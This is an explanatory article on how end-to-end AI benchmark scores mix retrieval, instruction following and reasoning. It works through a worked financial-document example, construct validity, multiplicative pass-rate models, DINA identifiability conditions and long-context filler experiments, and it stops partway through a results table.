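# Confounding in End-to-End AI Benchmarks: Separating Retrieval, Instruction Following and Generation from the Capability Being Tested

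## What an end-to-end benchmark score contains

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers run models on it to compare them and track progress. They usually report a single number, most often the percentage of tasks a model got right. Many benchmarks are *end-to-end benchmarks*, which score only the final result of tasks that require several skills or pieces of software. Readers tend to treat the score as a measure of one ability, such as reasoning or understanding very long texts. A benchmark's *target capability* is the ability its creators say it measures. A *confound* is anything else that changes the score and that readers could mistake for the target capability.

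### From question to mark

*DocDancer* (2026), a paper on AI agents that answer questions about documents, describes a test item about a 73-page financial document. The model has to find a company's advertising expense for fiscal 2015 ($714.3 million) in one section and its total revenue ($6,779.5 million) in a table elsewhere, then divide the first by the second to get about 0.105. Suppose the prompt also asks for a decimal and requires the reply to contain only JSON, a notation that programs can read easily. The reply that earns the point is then `{"ratio": 0.105}`. A *scorer*, which may be a fixed rule, a program or another AI model, turns the reply into a grade, here one point or zero.

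The model first has to follow the instructions. *Instruction following* means doing what the prompt asks, including its rules on format, length and method. A model that finds and understands everything in the report still gets zero if it overlooks the word "decimal" and gives the ratio as 10.5, meaning 10.5 percent. Such misreadings are common enough to matter. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, includes a manual review of nearly 200 wrong answers from four models. Among the errors that arose at the final-answer stage, 30.3% came from misinterpreting the question and 27.3% from faulty reasoning or calculation.

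The model must next find the two figures. In the *DocDancer* example, a baseline model searched by keyword, landed on passages about marketing, and used the marketing expense instead of the advertising expense, which gave a ratio of 0.122. Reaching the right page is only part of this step. In *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark built on financial documents, many failures occurred after the system had already found partly relevant evidence. A model would open the right table but read the wrong row, or find a paragraph about the right company but miss the time period.

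Even after finding both figures, the model can divide revenue by advertising and answer 9.49, or mistake a figure in thousands for one in millions. The boundary between this step and the previous one is unclear. Answering correctly requires recognizing that "marketing" and "advertising" are different in this company's accounts, so the 0.122 could be called a failure of search or of understanding. *DocDancer* attributes failures to single-pass retrieval and shallow aggregation together.

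The model must then write its answer in a form the scorer can read. A human reader would accept "Advertising came to about 10.5% of revenue", but a scorer that expects JSON cannot parse it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) labels an output "parse" when a program cannot read it in the required format, and "conversion" when the cited evidence supports the correct answer but the answer given has the wrong value, name or form. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% used structured response formats such as JSON for at least some items.

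A scorer can reject an answer even when the model has done everything well. If a model replies `{"ratio": 0.1054}`, its answer is closer to the true quotient than the stored answer is, but a scorer that requires an exact match will reject it. The scorer is at fault unless the prompt specified three decimal places. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a real case in which a grader penalized "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". According to Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

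Each of these mistakes produces the same zero. The item is a *conjunctive task*, which succeeds only if every required skill succeeds. If the steps were independent, their success rates would multiply. Averaging over hundreds of such items does not reveal which mistakes caused the failures. *XL-DocBench* (2026), another long-document benchmark, therefore records how often an agent reaches the right pages separately from how often it answers correctly. Two agents can have the same accuracy for different reasons. One that reaches the right pages but still answers badly probably has trouble following rules or putting its answer in the expected form, while one that seldom reaches them has a problem with page search or with assembling its context.

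### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Papers use the word "retrieval" for two tasks. *In-context retrieval* is finding the relevant passage in the model's prompt. *External retrieval* is finding documents outside the prompt with a search engine or similar tool.

The advertising question can test either kind of retrieval. If the tester pastes all 73 pages into the prompt, the model has to pick out two numbers from a very long input, which is in-context retrieval. If the report stays in a file and the model has to search it, the task calls for external retrieval, even though there is only one document. It also calls for in-context retrieval, since a page that the search tool returns may hold a hundred other numbers. A "retrieval failure" on such a task could therefore mean that the search tool never returned the right page or that the model overlooked a line on it, and these problems need quite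 different fixes.

*Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) separates retrieval from reading. Its system scores every page against the question and passes only the top few to a model that reads text and images. If the answer is in a revenue table on a page that was not selected, the model cannot read it, however capable it is. For comparison, the researchers also run conditions that skip the search and supply the pages that annotators marked as containing the answer. These pages are *gold evidence*, meaning documents or facts known to be enough to answer the question, which the tester gives to the model so that it does not have to find them.

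In a *closed-book condition*, the tester instead gives the model the question with no documents, to see what it can answer from training alone. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about a century of US Treasury Bulletins, some 89,000 pages. Leading models answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. Agents with access to the bulletins themselves averaged 34.1%. Given the closed-book result, memory probably accounts for little of that 34.1%, but the score still combines search, reading old scanned tables, and arithmetic.

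Agents of this kind depend on a *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model in a test. It supplies prompts and tools, retries failures and submits answers. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tests, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act on the results. The company adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the agent harness and the model together.

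### Construct validity

AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from educational and psychological testing, which had to deal with mixed scores long before AI did. A "construct" is an abstract quality, such as mathematical ability, that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Bean and colleagues identify the quality as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as answering the problems in a short free response, and the metric as exact match. GSM8K has construct validity to the extent that the task and metric together justify claims about reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman give a similar example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which people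 base claims about mathematical reasoning on accuracy at answering math problems. Only 53.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity. The first is *construct underrepresentation*, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark of "financial analysis" made up entirely of two-number ratios would have this defect. A reasoning benchmark that takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators has a subtler form of it. Bean and colleagues point out that the writers of such exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on these questions would not predict performance on larger numbers.

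The opposite threat is *construct-irrelevant variance*, in which the test is too broad and scores differ for reasons outside the target capability. The JSON rule in the advertising item may be a source of this variance. Messick holds that every assessment has both threats, so the practical question is how large they are.

Irrelevant features can push a score in either direction. They can make a test too hard for some test-takers, as in the usual example of a mathematics test with a heavy reading load. Abedi, Lord and Plummer (1997), in *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance*, analyzed eighth-grade results from 1990 and 1992 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program. Students who mainly spoke a language other than English at home had lower mathematics scores than students who mostly spoke English. That gap alone could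 reflect differences in schooling, but the relationship was stronger on longer questions with more complex language, as one would expect if the English were lowering some students' scores. Longer questions may also contain harder mathematics, so the pattern does not prove this. Statisticians call this pattern an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable (language background) depends on another (the wording of the question).

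Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy. Messick mentions a reading test whose passage some examinees already know well. *The Rasch Model as a Construct Validation Tool* (Baghaei, 2008) also mentions items that "test-wise" examinees can solve because they are familiar with tests. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a question whose answer appeared in its training data. If a website had published the 2015 advertising ratio and the model had memorized it, the model could answer 0.105 without opening the report and get the same mark as if it had read the report and done the division. A closed-book run, in which the model answers without access to the report, can catch this.

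### A confound depends on the claim

Whether a step in the advertising item is a confound depends on what the score is cited as evidence of. Obeying the JSON rule is a confound if a developer cites the score as evidence of numerical reasoning, but it is the target if the developer cites the score as evidence of instruction following, in which case the difficulty of the division is a confound. Messick, who calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", gives a similar example from school mathematics. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader quality that US teaching standards define to include it.

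Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The researchers ran it through the public chat websites because that is where people actually upload such files. They state that the score describes the deployed product, including its file reader and hidden system prompt, and not the language model in isolation. That is the right measurement for someone choosing a product, but it becomes confounded when a reader applies it to the model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking had the best score on the benchmark's expert-level questions (59.3%) but got only 6% on questions about hyperlinks in Word documents. It seems more likely that the product's file reader drops the links before the model sees the text than that the model cannot reason about them, though a test through the chat window cannot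 settle this.

Many benchmarks are intentionally broad. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined their target as a composite of several abilities. "Agentic capabilities", for example, may include recognizing what a user intends and producing structured output. These sub-abilities are legitimate parts of the target, and Bean and colleagues recommend also measuring each one separately. Whether a fix helps also depends on how broad the claim is. Giving the model gold evidence removes a confound if the claim is about arithmetic, but it removes part of the target if the claim is about analyzing long documents.

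### The score as a chain of functions

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, put the machinery around the model into one formula. They published it with an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, in which a single choice of set-up could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Without the subscripts that identify the benchmark, it reads:

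S = A(E(I(*m*, P(D))))

S is the reported score and *m* is the model. The other letters stand for stages, read from the inside out because each stage works on the previous one's output.

| Letter | Stage | In the advertising item | A change that can move the score with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Dataset | The report, the question and the stored answer 0.105 | An annotator stores 0.122 by mistake |
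| P | Prompt specification | The wording of the request and the JSON rule | The prompt no longer mentions "decimal" |
| I | Inference, the running of the model | The limit on reply length, the degree of randomness | The limit cuts the reply off before the answer |
| E | Extraction and scoring | The code that pulls out the number and compares it | The scorer accepts any answer within 1% |
| A | Aggregation | The averaging of marks over all items | Each document counts equally, instead of each question |

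The model appears only in I. A score therefore depends on the model, the dataset, the prompt, the way the model is run, the scorer and the averaging rule. Quoting the score as a property of the model alone assumes, without saying so, that the rest are fixed.

Holding the rest fixed for every model does not solve the problem, because the same prompt and scorer can affect two models differently, which is again an interaction. Bean and colleagues note that complex instructions can reduce the performance of weaker models disproportionately, so a gap in "reasoning" scores may be partly a gap in handling instructions. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks treated compliance with an output format as something to evaluate. They also distinguish the reliability of the measurement, which is their subject, from construct validity, since a benchmark can be reproducible and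 internally consistent and still fail to measure the real-world capability it claims to represent.

The formula separates the model from the rest of the system, but not the model's skills from one another. When the whole report is in the prompt, the model understands the request, finds the two figures, divides them and writes the JSON in a single step, I(*m*, P(D)).

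## Why one pass rate cannot show which skill failed

Suppose a model passes 53.2% of the items on a benchmark made up of questions like the one about advertising expense. A simple account of that number divides each item into three steps. Let *r* be the share of items on which the model retrieves the right figures, *f* the share on which it follows the instructions, and *g* the share on which it generates the right answer, which here means choosing the right division and carrying it out. If an item requires all three steps to succeed, and success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the expected score is

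S = *r* × *f* × *g*

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, proves this rule for any number of stages. The second "if" is the independence assumption. It rarely holds exactly, but even when it does, a single score cannot show which skill failed.

Benchmark questions often require several skills. *SkillEval* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed to solve each of 9,523 benchmark questions, and the model listed an average of 2.9 per question.

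### Different skills, same score

Three invented models show what the product hides.

| Model | Retrieval *r* | Instruction following *f* | Reasoning *g* | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.532 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.532 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.513 |

A and B have the same score and reason equally well, but they need different fixes. A breaks the format or some other rule on 30% of items, and a clearer prompt might fix much of that. B fails to find the figures on 30% of items, and rewording the JSON rule will not help. C reasons best but scores lowest because it breaks the rules most often. Anyone who reads this benchmark as a test of reasoning will wrongly rank A above C.

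The score does set a minimum for each skill. Since *r* and *f* cannot exceed 1, *g* cannot be lower than S, so a score of 0.532 is compatible with any *g* from 0.532 to 1. At the low end, the model retrieves and follows instructions perfectly, and every failure is a reasoning failure. A *g* of 1 would mean that all the failures come from retrieval or instruction following, for instance with *r* and *f* at about 0.73 each. The range narrows as scores rise, so a single score is least informative about reasoning on hard benchmarks. An agent that scores 34.1%, the average on OfficeQA Pro, could be reasoning correctly on anywhere from 34.1% to 100% of the questions, assuming that it never reached a right answer by luck.

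A higher pass rate also doesn't show which skill improved. If the next version of A scores 0.608, its developer may have raised only instruction following, from 0.70 to 0.80. Raising only reasoning, from 0.80 to about 0.91, would have produced the same gain.

### Recovering the parts with extra runs

A tester can separate the three rates by running the same items again with one source of failure removed. Giving the model gold evidence removes *r* from the product and leaves *f* × *g*. If format is the only instruction the model breaks, accepting answers in any format removes *f* and leaves *r* × *g*. Making both changes leaves only *g*.

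| Model | Model searches, strict format | Gold evidence, strict format | Model searches, any format | Gold evidence, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.532 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.532 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.513 | 0.54 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

For A, the original score divided by the gold-evidence score is *r* = 0.532 / 0.56 = 0.95, and the original score divided by the any-format score is *f* = 0.532 / 0.76 = 0.70. The last column gives *g* = 0.80 directly. A and B, which the original score did not distinguish, differ by 20 points in each of the two middle columns, and C is the best reasoner.

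Three of the four runs would have been enough, because the product model predicts the fourth score from the other three. For A, it predicts 0.56 × 0.76 / 0.532 = 0.80. Running the fourth anyway tests the product model. If there is no interaction, the product of the first and last scores equals the product of the middle two. For A, 0.532 × 0.80 and 0.56 × 0.76 both equal 0.4256.

Psychologists have long used this check because they face the same problem with mental processes they can observe only through a combined result. Sternberg (2001) explains the logic in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. Suppose a measurement is the product of the contributions of two processes, and one manipulation changes only the first process while another changes only the second. Then applying both manipulations should multiply the measurement by the product of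 their separate effects. Gold evidence multiplies A's score by 1.053, free choice of format multiplies it by 1.429, and the two together multiply it by 1.504, the product of the separate effects. Sternberg stresses that an experimenter with only a combined measurement has to run every combination of the manipulations, since the prediction is about how their effects combine. A tester who runs the benchmark only once as published and once with gold evidence can compute a value for *r* but cannot check it.

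The check works, for example, if replacing the 73-page report with two short extracts also helps A remember the format rule, so that *f* rises from 0.70 to 0.80 whenever the tester supplies gold evidence. The gold-evidence score is then 0.64, and the division gives *r* = 0.83, although A finds the figures 95% of the time. The two products are now 0.4256 and 0.4864. Because they differ, the tester knows not to trust the 0.83.

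Now suppose that the shorter prompt does not change *f* but improves reasoning from 0.80 to 0.90. The four scores become 0.532, 0.63, 0.76 and 0.90, and both products equal 0.4788. The check passes, yet the estimate of *r* is 0.84, which is again too low. Gold evidence removes both the search and the long input, so the estimate of retrieval wrongly includes the effect of the long input. The check can detect an effect of gold evidence on instruction following because the design varies the format rule separately, but it cannot detect an effect on reasoning because the design does not vary reasoning. A tester who suspects this problem can pad the gold evidence with irrelevant pages until the prompt is as long as before.

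Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, makes a similar point about psychology. Separate processes may imply a certain pattern in the data, but experimenters usually want to infer the processes from the pattern. Failing the check does not show which hypothesis is wrong, because, as Sternberg notes, such a test bears on several together: that the processes are separate, that their contributions multiply, and that those contributions are uncorrelated.

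A tester reading the four numbers has to choose between comparing differences and comparing ratios. Gold evidence adds 2.8 points to A's score under strict formatting and 4 points under free formatting, so someone who compares differences will report an interaction, while someone who compares ratios will find none. This problem is well known in epidemiology, where *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) treats additive and multiplicative interaction side by side. VanderWeele warns in an earlier article that an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. For a conjunctive task, the ratio is the natural choice because the product model makes predictions about ratios.

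Random variation can also hide an interaction. If each of the four runs used its own 500 items, chance alone could easily move the ratio of A's two products by 13% in either direction. The interaction in the first example, where gold evidence helped with the format rule, changes that ratio by 12.5%, so it might well go undetected in a benchmark of this size. Using the same items in all four runs usually reduces this variation.

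### When the skills are not independent

If a model needs three skills to pass each item, and each skill succeeds on 90% of items independently of the others, the model passes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of items. Without the independence assumption, the pass rate can range from 70%, when no two skills fail on the same item, to 90%, when all three fail on the same items.

*Odds Law* proves an upper and a lower bound on the pass rate. An item passes only if all three skills succeed on it, so the pass rate cannot exceed the lowest of the three skills' success rates. Here that upper bound is 90%, which the model reaches if all three skills fail on the same 10% of items. Because each skill fails on 10% of items, at most 30% of items can contain a failure, so the pass rate is at least 70%. It is exactly 70% if no item has more than one failure.

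For A, the same reasoning gives a floor of 45% and a ceiling of 70%. A's three skill rates do not determine its score, which also depends on how the failures overlap. The earlier range for *g*, 0.532 to 1, holds without the independence assumption, because it requires only that no conjunctive score can exceed the rate of any required skill.

Failures at different steps can overlap because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of a benchmark's items concern short, tidy reports and half concern long, messy ones. Model D always succeeds at all three steps on the tidy reports, but succeeds at each step only 40% of the time on the messy ones. Within each half, the steps are independent. Each of D's skills has an average success rate of 0.70 over the whole benchmark, and the product of the three averages is 0.343. D's actual score is 0.532, the average of 1 on the tidy half and 0.4 ×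 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 on the messy half. This is the same score as A and B, although D has a different set of skills.

The extra runs give misleading results for D. With gold evidence it scores 0.58, and dividing 0.532 by 0.58 gives *r* = 0.92, although D's true average retrieval rate is 0.70. The 0.92 is its retrieval rate on the items where it gets everything else right, and most of those are tidy reports. The check does detect a mismatch, since 0.532 × 0.70 is 0.372 while 0.58 × 0.58 is 0.336. But the skills do not interact within either half of the benchmark, so the mismatch comes entirely from mixing easy and hard items.

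Sternberg anticipated this. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated, and uncontrolled conditions that vary from trial to trial can make them correlated. His remedy is to take the logarithm of each measurement before averaging, which turns products into sums. This doesn't work on failed items, because they score zero and zero has no logarithm. A benchmark tester can instead group items by difficulty and apply the check within each group, which removes the mismatch for D.

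The product holds without any assumption if each factor is measured only on the items that passed the earlier steps. The pass rate then equals the share of items on which retrieval succeeds, times the share of those on which the model also follows the instructions, times the share of the remaining successes on which it also reasons correctly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), which derives guarantees for reasoning in several stages, notes that such factors need not equal the success rates of the stages on their own. A model's score on a separate reasoning test may therefore differ from the *g* in the formula.

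Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how large this difference can be for one kind of skill. They gave language models writing tasks with one to ten simple, compatible rules, such as including a keyword or using a certain number of bullet points, and checked every rule with a program. They then used two versions of the multiplication rule to predict how often a model would satisfy all the rules in a prompt. The first multiplied the success rates for rules given one at a time, and with ten rules its predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. The second multiplied the success rates for individual rules measured inside ten-rule prompts, and its average error was only 2 points.

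So the rules interfered with one another, but once the researchers allowed for this, failures on different rules were close to independent. Some of the interference was large. In a companion test with programming problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code under a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 97% to 2%. These models date from 2024, and current models are far stronger and may show less interference. The experiment also covers only one family of skills. The share of programs that worked correctly stayed fairly stable as the researchers added style rules, which suggests that formatting demands did little harm to the programming. That gives the wider model some support.

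*SWE-IF* (2025), a coding benchmark that also checks compliance with instructions, reports that most advanced models scored below 50 out of 100 when they had to satisfy three or more instructions at once. The paper attributes the drop to the success rates for each instruction multiplying together, noting that even the best models scored below 90 on a single instruction. But a model that follows one instruction 90% of the time would follow all of three independent instructions about 73% of the time. Multiplication alone would bring it below 50% only if it followed each instruction less than about 79% of the time. Some of the models may be that weak on single instructions, but for any that aren't, interference between instructions must account for part of the drop.

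### Why the full table of results may not help

Besides an average, a benchmark produces a table of which models passed which items. With enough models and items, it might be possible to infer the separate skills from the pattern of passes and failures. Statisticians in educational testing have worked out exactly when this is possible for one widely used model of conjunctive tasks.

Their tools, *cognitive diagnosis models*, use pass-or-fail results to infer which skills each test-taker has. Researchers have begun to apply them to AI. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), for example, uses one to evaluate language models on financial knowledge. These models start from a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each test item and a column for each skill. A cell contains 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 otherwise. The advertising question would have a 1 under retrieval, instruction following and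 reasoning.

The simplest model for conjunctive items is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate". It treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. A test-taker with every skill that an item requires passes it, except for an occasional *slip*. A test-taker who lacks one or more of those skills fails, except for an occasional lucky *guess*. Having other skills in abundance does not compensate. In symbols,

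P(pass) = 1 − slip rate, for a test-taker with all the required skills

P(pass) = guess rate, for everyone else

Each item has its own slip rate and guess rate. In the advertising example, a memorized ratio counts as a guess if the model could not have found it in the report, and a correct answer of 0.1054 counts as a slip if an exact-match scorer rejects it.

The statistician has to estimate these rates and the share of test-takers who have each possible combination of skills. The estimates are meaningful only if the model is *identifiable*, that is, if different sets of values always predict different results. If two sets predict the same results, no amount of data can show which one is correct.

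Suppose every item on a test requires both retrieval and reasoning. Test-takers who can only retrieve, can only reason, or can do neither all lack something each item requires, so they all pass each item at its guess rate. Any pattern of passes and failures is therefore equally likely for all three groups. The results can show how many test-takers have both skills, but not how many of the rest lack retrieval, reasoning or both. A population in which 20% have both skills, 70% have neither and 5% have each one alone will produce the same results as one in which 20% have both, 10% have neither and 35% have each one alone. Almost everyone who fails in the first population lacks both skills, while most of those who fail in the second lack only one.

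Gu's *Generic Identifiability of the DINA Model and Blessing of Latent Dependence* shows that the problem remains if the test adds items for only one of the skills. If some items require just retrieval and others require both retrieval and reasoning, test-takers who can only retrieve can be identified, but those who can only reason still look the same as those who can do neither.

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, settled what a test needs in general. They proved that the DINA model is identifiable if its Q-matrix meets three conditions, and that it is not identifiable if any of them fails:

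1. For each skill, at least one item requires that skill and no other.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table. In other words, for any two skills, some remaining item requires one and not the other.

Applied to retrieval, instruction following and reasoning, the theorem gives these verdicts on some small tests.

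| Items in the test | Single-skill item for each skill? | Three items per skill? | Remaining columns differ? | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six items that require all three skills | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| One single-skill item per skill, three items that require all three skills | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One single-skill item per skill, one item for each pair of skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
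| One single-skill item per skill, one for retrieval and instructions, one for retrieval and reasoning, two that require all three skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is an end-to-end benchmark. The second keeps the end-to-end items and adds a pure test of each skill, which is how many people would try to fix such a benchmark. Perhaps surprisingly, this fails, because every end-to-end item needs all the skills, which leaves the guess rates on the single-skill items undetermined. The last two rows avoid this problem by including items that need some of the skills but not others.

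Gu and Xu also showed that a larger sample does not fix a badly designed test. They simulated 100,000 test-takers on a test of two skills, with one single-skill item for each and eight items that required both. In one set of estimates, the guess rates on the two single-skill items were 20% each. In another, they were 32% and 5%. Both sets fitted the data equally well, as do infinitely many others. For the design in the third row of the table, however, the estimates became steadily more accurate as the simulated sample grew from 400 to 2,000.

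The gold-evidence run turns an item that requires all three skills into one that requires only instruction following and reasoning. The any-format run removes the need to follow instructions, and combining the two leaves an item that requires only reasoning. The four runs therefore include a single-skill item for reasoning but none for retrieval or instruction following, so the first condition is not met. A model that cannot reason will fail all four runs, whether or not it can retrieve. If *g* is zero, all four scores are zero, and the product formula gives *r* as zero divided by zero. To learn about retrieval in such a model, a tester needs a direct measure, such as XL-DocBench's record of whether the agent reached the right pages. To test instruction following, the tester could supply the ratio and ask the model only to put it into JSON.

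### Limits of the theorem

The DINA model treats each skill as either present or absent, which seldom fits AI models. Model A retrieves the right figures 95% of the time and model B 70% of the time, but DINA classifies each as simply having or lacking the skill. Its slip rates belong to items, so they cannot represent one model slipping more often than another. The theorem is best understood as a result about what can be learned from conjunctive items. The percentages in the product model are a separate and more realistic description of a single system.

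Gu distinguishes violations of the three conditions that always ruin the estimates from violations that do so only in special cases. If a skill has no item of its own, or if only one item requires it, some of the population shares cannot be recovered, whatever their true values. Two items per skill can be enough, however, if the skill is statistically related to the others among the test-takers. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (Gu and Xu, 2018) gives an example with two skills and two single-skill items for each. If the skills are unrelated, quite different values produce the same probability for all 16 possible patterns of results. With almost any relation between the skills, this problem disappears. Skills tend to be correlated across AI models, so this exception may often apply.

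Other cognitive diagnosis models do not strictly need single-skill items. In the generalized version of DINA, each skill can raise the chance of passing by itself, so a test-taker with one of two required skills may do better than a test-taker with neither. An all-or-nothing item cannot show that difference. Gu explains that in such models every item may require several skills, as long as the test contains two sets of items in which each skill has an item that requires it, and meets a minor additional condition. Whether this helps with AI benchmarks depends on the scoring. If a benchmark gave partial credit for opening the right page, retrieval alone would raise the score. The advertising question gives no credit for finding the figures and then dividing them the wrong way round, so it is much closer to DINA.

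The conditions may also be less strict when one skill requires another, but Gu and Xu leave this possibility for later work. A model that cannot understand the request will probably not retrieve the right figures either. Some combinations of skills may therefore not exist, and the test does not have to distinguish those.

All of these results assume that the Q-matrix is correct, or at least that the data can reveal it. Gu and Xu warn that experts can fill it in wrongly and that the errors carry over into the skill profiles. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes manual labeling as increasingly infeasible for benchmark collections with thousands of items, and develops a way to estimate the matrix statistically. *SkillEval* relies on GPT-4o-mini for the labels, which initially produced 13,276 differently worded skills that the researchers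 then had to group. GPT-4o-mini worked from the text of each question, so it could list the mathematics required but could not infer that the scorer would reject a correct answer in the wrong format.

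## Experiments that vary the length and layout of the input

In 2023 Greg Kamradt published a test of in-context retrieval called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. The tester then varies the needle's depth and the haystack's length to find where the model starts to miss the needle. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack.

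Newer models came close to perfect scores, and many people concluded that they could handle long documents in general. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, describes this view and disputes it. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly.

The optimistic conclusion depended on the assumption that a model that can find a fact can also use it. If so, a model that answers a question correctly from one page but fails when the same page is part of a long report must have failed to find the page. In the product S = *r* × *f* × *g*, a longer input would lower retrieval but not change instruction following or reasoning.

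The needle test may overstate even the ability to search. In a typical item, the question and the needle share most of their words, so the model can match them without understanding much. NoLiMa, a variant of the test, removes the shared words. In one item, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model must know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need outside knowledge of this kind, so a wrong answer may be due to missing knowledge rather than a failure of search.

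A needle can also be easy to find because it looks out of place. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building haystacks from fictional biographies and using another biography as the needle. They found that out-of-place needles made the harder tasks easier, and that models retrieved numbers more easily than other details. The original test's design may have helped models in both ways.

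### Lengthening problems that models can already solve

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether finding the relevant information in a long input is enough for a model to answer correctly. They split short problems into a question and the evidence needed to answer it, then put filler between the two. They kept the evidence in one block at the start of the prompt, where earlier research suggested that models find text most easily.

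They used four kinds of problem:

- **Variable sums.** The evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- **GSM8K.** The evidence is a word problem with some worked steps, and the question asks for a particular quantity.
- **MMLU.** The evidence is the description in an exam problem, and the question has four answer options.
- **HumanEval.** The evidence is the definition and description of a function, and the model has to write the code.

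To check retrieval, the researchers used a separate prompt to instruct the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. They counted any difference from the original as a failure. They ran this check on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table compares the models' results, in percentages, without filler and with 30,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of Graham's essays.

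| Model and task | Correct, no filler | Correct, with essays | Exact copy, no filler | Exact copy, with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | 11.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 75.5 | 99.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 9.7 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |
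| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 33.8 | 97.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 |

Llama's MMLU result is the clearest, followed closely by Mistral's result on variable sums. Llama copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly at both lengths, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 points, to not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

In other rows copying got worse too, so search may explain part of the loss. With the essays in place, Llama failed to copy 17% of the variable-sum problems, which could account for at most 17 of the 85 points it lost. On GSM8K, Llama failed to copy 11% of the problems and lost 12.3 points of accuracy, so search could explain nearly all of that loss. Mistral's copying of MMLU problems fell by more than its accuracy did. The results at 15,000 tokens are a better comparison for that case, because Mistral copied slightly more problems than it had without filler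 but had already lost 16.9 points of accuracy.

### Blank, hidden and displaced filler

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with blank space as filler. In another version, they masked the filler. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens as it produces each new one. Masking blocks attention to the filler, so the model can draw only on the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short problem is that the evidence and the question have positions thousands of tokens apart.

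In another version, the researchers put the blank space before the evidence, so the input was long but the evidence was still right next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked filler between | Blank space before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
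| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
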